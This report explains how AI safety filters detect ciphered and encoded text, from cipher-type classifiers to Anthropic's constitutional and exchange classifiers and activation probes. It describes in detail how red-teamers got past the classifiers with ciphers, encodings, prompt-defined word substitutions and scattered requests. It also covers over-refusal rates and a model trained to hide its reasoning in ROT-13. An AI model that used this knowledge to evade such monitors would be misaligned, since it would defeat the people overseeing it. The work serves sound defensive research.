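A classifier can also learn accidental differences between positives and negatives, such as length. Base64 makes a text a third longer, hexadecimal without spaces doubles its length, and binary makes it eight times as long. If a developer encodes a set of answers and uses the originals as negatives, the positives will be longer on average, and the classifier can gain accuracy just by measuring length. Cutting positives and negatives to the same range of lengths after encoding removes this difference.

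In *Enhancing Classical Cipher Type Detection* (2025), Bastian, Esslinger and colleagues asked general language models to name ciphers after showing them some samples. When the ciphertexts varied in length, even these models tended to classify them mainly by length, and the researchers fixed the length at 100 characters for their experiments.

In *ACTS*, a rule that uses only file size identifies which of seven modern encryption algorithms produced a file with 47.2% accuracy, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The rule works because some algorithms produce output in blocks of 8 or 16 bytes. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, reaches 69.2% by also using statistics of the content. In a separate comparison, removing entropy and block statistics raised the forest's accuracy from 69.8% to 70.8%, which suggests that it relied mostly on structural cues such as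 size. File size is fair evidence for an investigator with an unknown file, but poor evidence for a chatbot filter because a user can ask for an answer of any length.

A classifier can also use missing spaces as a shortcut. Historical ciphers usually dropped spaces and punctuation, so Dalton and Stamp removed them from their texts. Leierzopf and colleagues gave their classifiers a yes-or-no feature for whether a text contains a space, which helps to separate certain historical ciphers. If only the ordinary texts in a training set have spaces, this feature would be enough to tell nearly all of them from the ciphertexts, and the classifier could then fail on `Ihhg wkh fdw dw qrrq.`, which keeps its spaces. Artley and Mehdiyev avoided this by leaving spaces in all their texts and putting everything in lowercase.

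A classifier can also memorize a key. In *Attention-Augmented LSTMs for Automatic Homophonic Ciphertext Decipherment*, Bruton, Beloucif and Megyesi (2026) trained neural networks to decipher codes in which several numbers can stand for the same letter. All the training keys came from one pool, in which each number always meant the same letter. On new texts with keys from that pool, the networks had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of about 0.98 or more. On texts with keys from outside the pool, the score never exceeded 0.08. Bruton and colleagues wanted the networks to work only on keys from the pool, because this lets historians check whether a document uses a known key. A developer who encodes a whole training set with one key would introduce the same limitation by accident.

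Leierzopf and colleagues describe an older experiment on five modern ciphers with a similar gap. Its classifier was 85 to 96% accurate when the training and test texts shared a key and 35 to 39% accurate when they did not. The same problem would arise with the collection of 120,000 prompts that Zychlinski and Kainan released with their characters-per-token filter. Its only Caesar shift is 3, so "the" always becomes `wkh`. A classifier trained on it could learn to look for `wkh` and miss the other 24 shifts.

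### Splitting, training and setting a threshold

Before training, developers set aside both source texts and schemes for testing, and they keep all versions of one source text on the same side of the split. A developer with 25 schemes might train on 80% of the source texts, encoded in 20 of the schemes. The developer can then test the classifier on new messages by using the remaining texts encoded in those 20 schemes, and on new schemes by using the same texts encoded in the five held-out ones. If the developer keeps adjusting the classifier to do better on those five schemes, they no longer count as held out.

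Training follows standard practice. The program runs the classifier on batches of examples, computes the loss and adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce it. Artley and Mehdiyev went through their 50,000 training texts ten times, measured accuracy on 2,500 validation texts after each pass, and kept the most accurate version. They then tested that version on another 2,500 texts.

Setting the threshold requires a large set of realistic negatives. Suppose a developer wants a false positive rate of 0.1% and has 10,000 ordinary texts that were not used in training. The developer sets the threshold just below the tenth-highest score, so that the classifier flags ten of these texts. With so few flagged, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100,000 texts, the range narrows to about 0.08% to 0.12%. Both ranges hold only if future messages resemble the sample.

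When new schemes appear after a classifier is in use, developers can extend it instead of starting again. In a second 2021 paper, *Detection of Classical Cipher Types with Feature-Learning Approaches*, Leierzopf, Mikhalev and colleagues trained a network on 30 ciphers and then added five more. The extended network reached 92.28% accuracy after 76 million further examples, while a network trained on all 35 from scratch needed 189 million to reach 92.26%. The extended network still recognized the earlier ciphers, although training a network on something new can reduce its accuracy on what it learned before.

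### What the classifier takes as input

One approach is to train a classifier on a fixed list of statistics computed from each text. In their first paper, Leierzopf and colleagues programmed 28 such features and kept 20 after testing. They kept the index of coincidence and the frequencies of letters and letter pairs but dropped entropy, presumably because the other features already contained its information.

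Some features target a particular cipher. Playfair uses a grid of 25 letters and replaces j with i, so one feature records whether the text contains a j. Another targets the Vigenère cipher, which shifts letters by amounts that repeat with the key. Under the key `dog`, it shifts the first letter by 3, the second by 14, the third by 6 and the fourth by 3 again. The varying shifts even out the letter counts, so the index of coincidence of the whole text falls below the English value. But a group made of every third letter keeps the English value, because all its letters have the same shift. The feature splits the text in this way for every key length from 1 to 15 and records the highest index.

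Leierzopf and colleagues trained several classifiers on these features, using texts of 100 characters and 56 classes. A feedforward neural network, which passes the features through successive layers of simple units, classified 80.24% of the texts correctly. The best random forest reached 74.35%, but it needed only about 3 million training examples, compared with 200 to 250 million for the network. The best earlier result on a comparable number of ciphers was 58.5%.

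The other approach is to give a network the raw characters and have it learn its own features. In their second paper, Leierzopf and colleagues tried this on the same task with an LSTM, which reads the text one character at a time and keeps a memory of earlier characters, and a Transformer, the design behind current language models, which compares every position in the text with every other.

| Classifier | Input | Accuracy |
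|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | Features | 78.31% |
| Random forest | Features | 73.50% |
| Transformer | Characters | 72.33% |
| LSTM | Characters | 72.16% |
| Naive Bayes | Features | 52.79% |
| All five combined | Both | 82.78% |

Combining only the three feature-based classifiers gave 78.67%, hardly better than the best of them alone. Adding the Transformer and the LSTM raised the figure further, which indicates that these two had learned regularities that the experts' features did not capture. For example, they did 10 to 20% better on the Myszkowski cipher, which reorders letters. The feature-based classifiers had a similar lead on Beaufort, a relative of Vigenère.

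A practical advantage of features for encoding detection is that they give the classifier the same number of inputs for a text of any length. Networks that read characters directly are also more sensitive to the training data. *Plaintext Structure Vulnerability* (2025) cites evidence that they can perform worse when the kind of plaintext or the length of the ciphertext changes.

A third option is to fine-tune a language model, which means continuing the training of a model that already knows ordinary language. Artley and Mehdiyev did this with BERT, a model from 2018 with 109 million parameters. Their texts averaged 177 characters before encoding and fell into six classes: substitution, reordered letters, a character shift, reversed words, reversed text and plain English. BERT reached 99.00% accuracy, the best of 13 combinations of model and tokenizer. (Its results for the separate classes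 average only 98.3%, so one of the published figures is probably wrong.)

BERT's tokenizer breaks enciphered words into short fragments, but the model could still classify them. The fragments may help, since the characters-per-token filter relies on them too. Averaged over all the models, accuracy was 96.13% with tokenizers that cut text into pieces of words, 92.31% with whole-word tokenizers and 89.40% with single characters. BERT raises the first average because it is about 12 times as large as the other models, but the smaller networks show the same pattern, with 95.6 to 95.8% on pieces of words and 88.3 to 90.5% on characters. Whole words worked worst when the model used a fixed vocabulary of ordinary English. Accuracy on substitution and reordered letters then fell to between 71 and 81%, because almost every enciphered word was unknown.

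Fragmentation increases the number of tokens in encoded text. With a GPT-4 tokenizer, Maskey and colleagues found that a Caesar shift multiplied the number of tokens by 2.5, Morse code by 6.9 and Bacon's cipher by 7.9. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so it can process only about an eighth as much of a message in Bacon's cipher as in English. A filter built on such a model has to process long texts in sections, or an attacker could place the encoded text beyond the token limit.

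### Confusions and text length

Classifiers tend to confuse ciphers that produce similar patterns in the text. The Vigenère cipher and the Hill cipher, which transforms blocks of letters with matrix multiplication, both make the letter counts more even, and classifiers in two early studies had trouble separating them. Dalton and Stamp's classifiers most often confused Enigma, the main German cipher machine of the Second World War, with Typex, a British machine derived from the commercial Enigma. They separated Japan's Purple more easily. Purple enciphered six letters of the alphabet differently from the other twenty, which shows in the letter counts.

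In *CipherSniffer*, the hardest classes to identify were reversed words and reversed text, because both produce the same words in a different order. Reversing each word of `feed the cat at noon` gives `deef eht tac ta noon`, and reversing the whole text gives `noon ta tac eht deef`. A classifier can only distinguish them by word order, such as whether `eht` comes before or after `tac`. Models that took single characters as input identified only 58 to 69% of the texts with reversed words.

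None of these confusions would harm an encoding filter, because both ciphers in each pair count as encoded. Only confusion with ordinary text matters. BERT recognized all of the roughly 417 plain texts in the *CipherSniffer* test, and the 13 models averaged 99.5%. However, zero errors in 417 texts is still compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.7%, and all the texts were news summaries.

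Accuracy also depends on the amount of text. Dalton and Stamp trained on 1,000 messages of 1,000 letters from each of five cipher machines, with a new text and key for every message. One of their models was a support vector machine, which separates the classes with the widest possible margin. Using letter-pair frequencies, it was 78.1% accurate on 1,000 letters, 68.5% on 300 and 52.7% on 50, compared with 20% for guessing. Short texts contain too few letter pairs for these statistics. A text of 50 letters has only 49, so most of the 676 possible pairs have a count of zero.

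Dalton and Stamp's best result, just over 97%, came from giving the support vector machine the raw sequence of 1,000 letters. Two odd results cast some doubt on this figure. A neural network with the same input reached 93.8% on 1,000 letters but only 20.1% on 950 and 69.9% on 500, which Dalton and Stamp attribute to settings tuned only for the full length. The letter-sequence models also did badly when each machine used one fixed key, although that should make the task easier. An accident in how the researchers generated the texts could explain both, and the results for letter pairs are a safer guide.

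Accuracy also falls as the number of classes grows. The second paper by Leierzopf and colleagues reports 99.96% accuracy with five ciphers, 94.44% with 30 and 85.24% with 40, all on 100-character texts. This is one reason Artley and Mehdiyev could reach 99% with six classes while the larger studies stayed near 80%. An encoding filter needs only two classes, encoded and ordinary, but each covers a much wider range of text.

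### General language models as classifiers

Developers could skip training and ask a general language model what kind of code a text is in. Bastian and colleagues compared this approach with the Neural Cipher Identifier, software that grew out of work by Leierzopf and colleagues and by then covered 60 ciphers and plain English. CrypTool, an open-source cryptography project, offers it as a free online tool. Bastian's team gave the language models 20 samples of each cipher, along with explanations of its typical features that the models had written themselves.

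| Task | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one of 61 types | 9.2% | 19.3% | 75.82% |
| Name one of 12 groups | 53.3% | 58.3% | 93.52% |

The comparison is not quite even. The language models saw texts of 100 characters, while the trained classifier's test texts had between 100 and 1,000. But the second task was easier for the language models, which only had to distinguish one cipher from each group. Their results for the 12 groups come from 60 texts, so the difference between GPT-4o and Llama is only three texts, but the gap to the trained classifier is far too large for chance to explain. Longer texts did not help the language models, and with 1,000 characters per sample the largest prompts grew to about 650,000 tokens.

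The trained classifier can only choose among the types it was trained on, so it mislabels text in any other cipher. An encoding filter could still flag such a text if the classifier labels it as another cipher rather than as "plain English".

Maskey and colleagues tested identification with fewer examples. They asked models to decrypt the text and name the encryption method, first with no examples and then with one for each of the nine methods.

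| Model | F1, no examples | F1, one example per method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Mistral Large | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Without examples, GPT-4o was usually right when it named a method (precision 0.95), but it correctly identified only 38% of the texts. Giving the models one example per method improved their results, but the gain may overstate what they learned about the ciphers in general. The benchmark uses a single key for each classical cipher, so the example probably used the same key as the test texts.

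All of these models date from 2024, so their scores are out of date. *ACTS* tests newer models, but on encrypted files, which are a different and in some ways harder task than text in a classical cipher. Without file names, three open models averaged 30.8%, and the best of them, Nemotron 3 Super, reached 37.3%. An AI agent able to run standard analysis tools on the files reached 41.3%, still well below the random forest's 69.2% on a larger set of similar files. When the file names contained the name of the algorithm, the three models averaged 71.7%. The benchmark leaves out the strongest closed models because of their cost, and those might do considerably better, particularly if they can write and run their own analysis programs. They would also be expensive to use for screening every message, whereas the Neural Cipher Identifier classifies a text in a fraction of a second on an ordinary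 web server.

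## How constitutional classifiers learn to flag ciphers

Anthropic guards its Claude models with filters called constitutional classifiers. These are language models trained further to recognize dangerous requests and answers, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "constitution" lists in plain language what is forbidden and what is allowed, and another language model generates training examples from it. Anthropic trains the filters to detect harmful meaning, but also to block coded communication whatever it says. They therefore apply the label rule that counts a text as positive if it is either encoded or harmful.

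Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Their system has an input classifier, which reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier, which reads only the model's answer. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues replaced this pair with a single classifier that reads the prompt and answer together, partly because attackers had found codes that the output classifier could not interpret without the prompt.

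### From written rules to training examples

The published constitution for chemical weapons has a harmful part, which covers acquiring, producing and dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and a harmless part, which covers subjects such as cooking, common medicines and school chemistry. The harmless part also lists crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier is meant to detect only content about chemical weapons.

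Sharma and colleagues gave these categories to a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to answer questions but not to refuse them. The model wrote prompts for every category, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. Another language model removed any refusals, because a refusal labeled "harmful answer" would teach the classifier to flag refusals as harmful.

Next, in a step called data augmentation, programs and language models translate the examples, paraphrase them, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks and change the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the conversation). They also combine these transformations, so a paraphrased request might appear in French inside a role-play. Each new version keeps the label of its original because the transformations are meant to preserve the meaning. For the first version of the system, Sharma and colleagues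 transformed harmless as well as harmful examples, which makes an unusual style a less reliable sign of harm.

They also had a language model invent new attacks from descriptions of known ones. These attacks, together with about as many harmless questions on the same topics, made up less than 2% of the training examples. Many of the invented attacks did not produce an answer to the harmful question, and training on those failed attacks made the classifiers worse. The later chemical-weapons classifiers did not use this source because its "harmless" questions were too close to the forbidden categories. Finally, the training set included a large pool of ordinary requests and answers to keep false alarms down.

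Sharma and colleagues do not list the ciphers in their training data and say that they left out some details for security. There is good evidence that the data contained some ciphers. The transformations in their test set included ciphers, and part of that set overlapped with the training transformations. Cunningham and colleagues also refer to ciphers that the input classifiers "are trained to block". Neither paper gives the schemes, the number of keys or the share of encoded examples, so an outsider cannot tell whether a particular code is new to the classifier, or whether the classifier has learned only a few common ones.

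### The rule against coded communication

With augmentation alone, the classifier would apply the harm rule to ciphered text, which works only if it can in effect decode the cipher. Sharma and colleagues therefore added a second reason to block a prompt. They trained the input classifier to flag attempts to set up coded communication or any other request for an answer that nobody could understand without seeing the prompt.

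The output classifier has no access to the messages in which a user and a model agree on a private code. This rule covers that gap through the input classifier, which reads those messages and can stop the conversation before the model writes anything.

Sharma and colleagues wrapped instructions, reproduced in the appendix, around each conversation before passing it to the input classifier. Under the first of two criteria, the classifier should flag a conversation that requests or provides information useful for causing widespread harm with chemicals. Under the second, it should flag one in which the user tries to teach the model a cipher, a new language or another form of encryption, "regardless of the actual content of the cipher or encryption". It should also flag anything so obfuscated that it is completely unintelligible, but not an innocent cake recipe just because it could in principle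 be a code for something else.

The table applies these instructions to some possible conversations.

| Conversation | Result under the published instructions |
|---|---|
| A user teaches the model a letter cipher and asks in it for a soup recipe | Flag |
| A novelist teaches the model an invented language | Flag |
| A message consists of unintelligible symbols | Flag |
| A "cake recipe" is obviously a recipe for a chemical weapon | Flag |
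| A user asks for an ordinary cake recipe | Do not flag |
| A student asks how the Enigma machine worked | Probably do not flag |
| A user asks for a harmless answer in Base64 | Unclear |

The Base64 case is unclear. The model already knows Base64, so the user is not teaching it anything, and Base64 is not encryption. The rule about answers that make no sense without the prompt does not apply either, since anyone can decode Base64. The classifier may still have learned from its examples to flag such requests. The rule is broad enough to treat the novelist's harmless invented language the same way as an attempt to hide a nerve-agent recipe. This causes some false alarms, but it means the classifier does not have to decode anything.

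The wrapper ends with an unfinished sentence, "The dialog was", which the classifier has to continue with either "harmful" or "not harmful". This makes classification ordinary next-token prediction, and the probability of each continuation can serve as a score. Sharma and colleagues found that this design did better than one that adds a separate scoring layer to the network. They suggest that it makes fuller use of what the model has already learned, adds no new parameters that could overfit, and lets developers explain the task in the prompt.

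The published wrapper for conversations was used both for the trained input classifier and for a baseline, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet given the same instructions without further training. A similar wrapper for answers includes an instruction to flag every answer in a cipher or a new language, whatever its content, but it was used only for an untrained baseline. The trained output classifier uses the separate scoring layer instead, and the paper describes training against coded communication only for the input classifier. It is therefore uncertain whether the trained output classifier learned to flag codes as such or only to recognize harmful answers, some of them in ciphers it could read.

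The rule against ciphers appears in the description of the training and in the wrappers. The constitution for chemical weapons does not mention ciphers. Sharma and colleagues do not explain how they produced the examples of coded communication.

### Stopping an answer partway

The output classifier has to work while the model is still writing, because chatbots show their answers as they generate them. After every token, a small layer called a value head turns the classifier's internal state into a number z. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts z into a probability between 0 and 1 that the complete answer will be harmful. As soon as the probability exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer, though the user keeps the text that has already appeared.

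Each training example has only one label y, for the answer as a whole, while the classifier must give a score after every token. Sharma and colleagues therefore compare every score with the same final label. For an answer with tokens t₁ to t_T, the training loss is

L = λ · L_NTP(t₁…t_T) + Σ L_BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁…t_k)), summed over k = 1 to T

L_BCE is the cross-entropy loss for a yes-or-no label, so the sum penalizes the classifier at each position where its score differs from y. L_NTP, weighted by λ, is the standard next-token prediction loss, which continues to train the classifier to model language while it learns the new task.

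The probability p can be the value head's output at the current token or the running maximum, which is the highest value the head has given so far. For example, suppose the head gives the four tokens of a harmless answer probabilities of 0.02, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05. The total cross-entropy loss is about 1.09. With the running maximum, the probabilities become 0.02, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.60, and the loss rises to about 2.77. The running maximum penalizes the spike more heavily because it carries the 0.60 forward to every later token. This matches how the system is used, since a single score above the threshold ends the answer even if later scores would have been low.

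But the running maximum has a drawback. At each position, training corrects only the highest score up to that point, which can make the process unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore blend the two versions:

p = (1 − ω) · σ(z_k) + ω · max σ(z_j), over j ≤ k

The weight ω starts at 0, so that every position receives a correction early on, and rises steadily to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training.

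An output classifier can stop an answer after harmful text has already reached the user. To measure how often this happens, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 outputs from attack prompts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. For each answer the output classifier had stopped, they kept only the text up to the token where its score crossed the threshold. Of these fragments, 117 were harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts. Even if every unblocked answer was also harmful, harmful text would have reached the user in only about 4.5% of attempts.

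Encoded answers probably leak less before the classifier stops them, because they need more tokens to convey the same message. But the classifier may also need more tokens to recognize a code than a plain recipe, and the paper does not measure this.

A classifier's effectiveness also depends on the software around it. During one test, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One report looked like a complete success for the attacker until the researchers traced it to this error.

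### Tests on attacks outside the training data

To test the chemical-weapons classifiers, Sharma and colleagues disguised ten harmful questions by combining known jailbreaks, new attacks from their own testing, and text transformations such as ciphers, translation and rewording. They kept only the prompts that drew a harmful answer from a model without safety training. They then set aside 5,681 of these prompts whose attack methods and transformations had not been used to augment the training data. Some of these were designed specifically to get past classifiers.

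The model blocked about 95% of the held-out attempts with the classifiers, but only 14% when it relied on its own safety training. Anthropic's announcement of the method (2025) reports what appears to be the same test. Successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4%, but the announcement describes the test set as 10,000 generated prompts, "including many of the most-effective attacks on current LLMs". If some of those attacks were also in the training data, the result is weaker evidence that the classifiers block unfamiliar ones.

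The result is also weak evidence about ciphers in particular, because the paper does not break it down by type of attack. If 4.4% of the prompts had used ciphers, every cipher could have succeeded while everything else failed, or the classifiers could have stopped every cipher, and either case could produce the same total. With 5,681 attempts, the overall margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, but a rate for the next unfamiliar cipher is much more uncertain because the attempts share ten questions and an unstated number of transformations.

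The test may also miss some successful ciphers. A language model read each attack prompt and wrote instructions for decoding the likely answer. A language model then applied these instructions, and the grader scored the decoded text. If the decoder failed on a correct answer in a difficult cipher, the grader would have counted the attack as a failure. The researchers may have already removed such attacks when they discarded prompts that seemed not to work on an unguarded model. The classifier faces a similar difficulty, although the decoder had the advantage of seeing the prompt.

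In an experiment with a quarter of the usual training data, Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers generally caught more attacks at a fixed false positive rate when the training data included more transformations. Larger classifiers and more training data also improved detection, and the larger input classifiers lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. The transformations result supports training on many kinds of disguise, but the paper does not name the transformations, so it does not show that training on some ciphers helps with others.

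Surprisingly, the output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the held-out attacks were new forms of prompt, which made them unfamiliar to the input classifier, but the answers they produced were not necessarily unfamiliar to the output classifier. A user can ask for Base64 in a completely new way and still get ordinary Base64. Second, the held-out set seemed to contain more attacks that made the model perform badly, and the output classifier may have been more likely to flag the confused answers that resulted. Neither explanation implies that an output classifier can recognize a new encoding scheme.

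### What human attackers found

In 2024 Anthropic invited outside testers to attack an early version of its constitutional classifiers. The 183 who took an active part spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of them found one. The testers tried encoding schemes among many other methods, but the best attacks reworded the questions to look innocent or produced very long answers that scored points with the automatic grader.

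That early version was extremely strict, so its success does not show that a usable filter would work equally well. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a less strict system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a method that Anthropic judged universal. The most successful strategies included using ciphers and encodings to get past the output classifier and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

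This is the clearest published evidence on how the first system handled ciphers, and it is unfavorable to the output classifier. Anthropic does not say how many attacks of each kind succeeded, so a detection rate cannot be calculated. The conditions also favored the attackers, because they received immediate feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week, although it could have done so in normal use.

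### From 44% refusals to 0.38%

The early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Sharma and colleagues had put robustness first, but that refusal rate made the system impractical to deploy. An improved version with the same set of forbidden subjects lowered the false positive rate to about 1.74%. It was also more robust on a sample of the testers' prompts, although nobody had yet designed attacks against it.

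The chemical-weapons version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, or 19 conversations. Anthropic reported in its announcement that this increase was not statistically significant. Part of the improvement over 1.74% may come from the narrower subject, since these classifiers did not have to look for biological or nuclear weapons.

The improvement came largely from better harmless training examples and better thresholds. The researchers greatly expanded the harmless part of the constitution, and classifiers trained without that part caught far fewer attacks at the same false positive limits. The researchers then searched for the pair of thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping refusals below set limits on ordinary conversations and on harmless questions that sound sensitive.

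People who asked about chemistry still had more trouble than others. In 1,000 chemistry conversations, Claude refused 3.6% of requests and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The false positive rate was 26% on very difficult chemistry exam questions, compared with 1.5% on an easier set. Larger classifiers produced fewer false positives, which suggests that the smaller ones were not capable enough at chemistry to recognize that the harder questions were safe.

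None of these tests measured refusals among people who use codes for innocent purposes, such as puzzle designers or the novelist in the table. The overall refusal rate would hardly reveal a problem. If one conversation in 10,000 involved an invented code, refusing all such conversations would raise that rate by only 0.01 percentage points.

### Reading the answer beside the prompt

After the public test, attackers kept finding ways past the separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues sort these attacks into two groups. In one, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that it makes sense only when read with the prompt. In the other, the attacker breaks up a harmful request, scatters the pieces through harmless text and has the model reassemble them.

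A classifier sometimes needs to see the prompt to interpret the answer. In a harmless example, a user and a model agree to write "flour" for cement and "sugar" for sand, so the model's instructions for mixing mortar read like the start of a cake recipe. A classifier that sees the prompt can tell these instructions from a real recipe, but no amount of training on answers alone would be enough, because the same sentence is about baking in nearly every other conversation.

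An exchange classifier reads both sides of the conversation. It first assesses the prompt alone, as an input classifier does. Once the model starts to answer, the classifier assesses the new tokens in small batches, each time with the prompt and the earlier part of the answer as context. The system stores the computations for text it has already processed, so it does not have to repeat them for every batch.

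Exchange classifiers also help against requests that are split into pieces and scattered through a prompt. Each piece may look harmless, but the model has to assemble them before it can answer. Cunningham and colleagues observed that the reassembled text often resembles the ciphers that input classifiers learn to block. In one of their examples, the model writes out the hidden question with symbols between all the letters. An exchange classifier can flag this odd-looking text when it appears, while a classifier that sees only the prompt has to predict what the pieces will form.

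Cunningham and colleagues ran their standard input classifier on prompts and answers together instead of training a special model for the purpose. Its training against coded communication in prompts thus seems to carry over to coded text in answers. But they did not compare classifiers trained with and without ciphers, so other parts of the training may explain the result.

Disguises also lower the quality of the answers an attacker gets. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack that combined scattered requests with disguised answers, and to 49% under another of the same kind. Neither attack used a disguise that depended on the prompt. The difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find codes that reduce answer quality less.

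### How much better exchange classifiers are

Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by again paying people to attack them. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table gives the results for four systems. The two-stage system sends only suspicious conversations to its larger exchange classifier. The final system does the initial screening with a linear probe, a classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations and takes very little compute.

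| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the separate classifiers, but it faced only about a third as many queries. At the separate classifiers' rate, the expected number in a sample of that size is 13 × 226/695, or about 4.2. The exchange classifier had two, which is weak evidence that it is less vulnerable. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and the 15 discoveries fell at random among the queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer about a quarter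 of the time.

The most serious attacks are even weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Four attacks on the older system produced answers to all eight questions at the required level, compared with one on the exchange classifier, where 1.3 would be expected at the older system's rate. The attacker needed 100 hours to find that one, while the other four took an average of 27 hours. These times are self-reported, and a single case is a weak basis for comparison.

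Pooling the results from all the exchange systems makes the case stronger. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with nearly 19 expected at the older rate. If there were no real difference, a result this low would occur only about 4 or 5% of the time. But the later systems also had newer and better classifiers, and the researchers changed half of the questions and raised the rewards, so the improvement cannot be credited to the exchange design alone. The systems also guarded different models, though Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference because earlier results suggest that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

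The case for reading prompts and answers together therefore rests less on these counts than on the fact that some coded answers cannot be understood without their prompts. As with the earlier tests, the results do not separate ciphers from other attacks, and a low count does not mean an attack is impossible. Expert testers outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

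### The final system's flag rate

The final system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. The classifiers ran on real conversations without affecting them. The linear probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combined both scores to make the final decision.

In its summary, Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. That comparison exaggerates the progress, because the 0.38% comes from a different sample and an earlier set of classifiers, and was too small an increase to be statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design on production traffic, it refused 0.073%. The final system refuses about a third less than that, but slightly more than the two exchange systems before it. Its main advantage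 is that its classifiers need only 3.5% as much computation as the older pair, whereas the single exchange classifier needed 50% more than the pair.

Anthropic also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system flagged. Some of these flags may have been correct, so the false positive rate could be a little lower. Even at 0.05%, a service that receives ten million queries a day would flag 5,000 of them.

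### Safeguards on Anthropic's models in late 2026

More capable models have led Anthropic to accept more false alarms again. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the safeguards cover certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. At first, even the question "What is protein?" triggered them, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

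The 5% is not directly comparable with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, because the safeguards cover more subjects and a session can contain many queries. If each query had a 0.25% chance of triggering them, a session of 20 queries would do so about 4.9% of the time. A false alarm also does less harm than it did, because a flagged user of Fable 5 gets an answer from the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead of a refusal. This could be a reasonable compromise for a filter that flags codes regardless of content, since a harmless puzzle would still get an answer.

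Later versions have reduced the number of false alarms. Anthropic says in its system card for Fable 5.1 that the classifiers would continue to block some harmless requests because the model's cybersecurity skills called for a wider safety margin. They produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch but were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model, with Mythos offered to approved organizations and Fable adding strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards for everyone else. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer unnecessary blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing.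 These comparisons combine all kinds of requests, so they do not show whether the classifiers have become better or worse at recognizing ciphers.

Anthropic has also added a check that extends the idea of judging an answer in context. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude receives a short instruction after each answer to assess the safety of the conversation. The model doing the assessment has therefore already processed any code the user set up and produced the coded answer itself. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. A 1% false positive rate is 20 times the final system's flag rate on Sonnet 4.5 and would be too high for refusing requests outright, but it is easier to accept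 here because the assessments help decide which conversations people should review.

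## Detecting ciphers from a model's internal activations

A filter that reads only text has just the encoded text to work from. The model that writes that text must represent the original message in order to encode it, so its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) may reveal the hidden message. A linear probe, like the one that does the first screening in Anthropic's final system, reads these activations. But most published probes are meant to detect harm rather than encoding, and it can be hard to tell whether a probe has learned to detect harm or encoding.

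### What a model represents while it writes in code

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers that each change it. The model chooses the next token using only the last layer's output, so the earlier lists can contain information that never appears in the text.

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a model with 70 billion parameters to write its reasoning in ROT-13, which shifts each letter 13 places, and its answers in English. A text filter would receive strings such as `Ebbfriryg jnf vaqrrq obea`, which means "Roosevelt was indeed born". Fang and Marks used the logit lens, which converts activations from an earlier layer into words as if they came from the last layer. In the later middle layers, the most likely word was often the English translation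 of the ciphered word that the model was completing. The match was best around layer 58 of 80.

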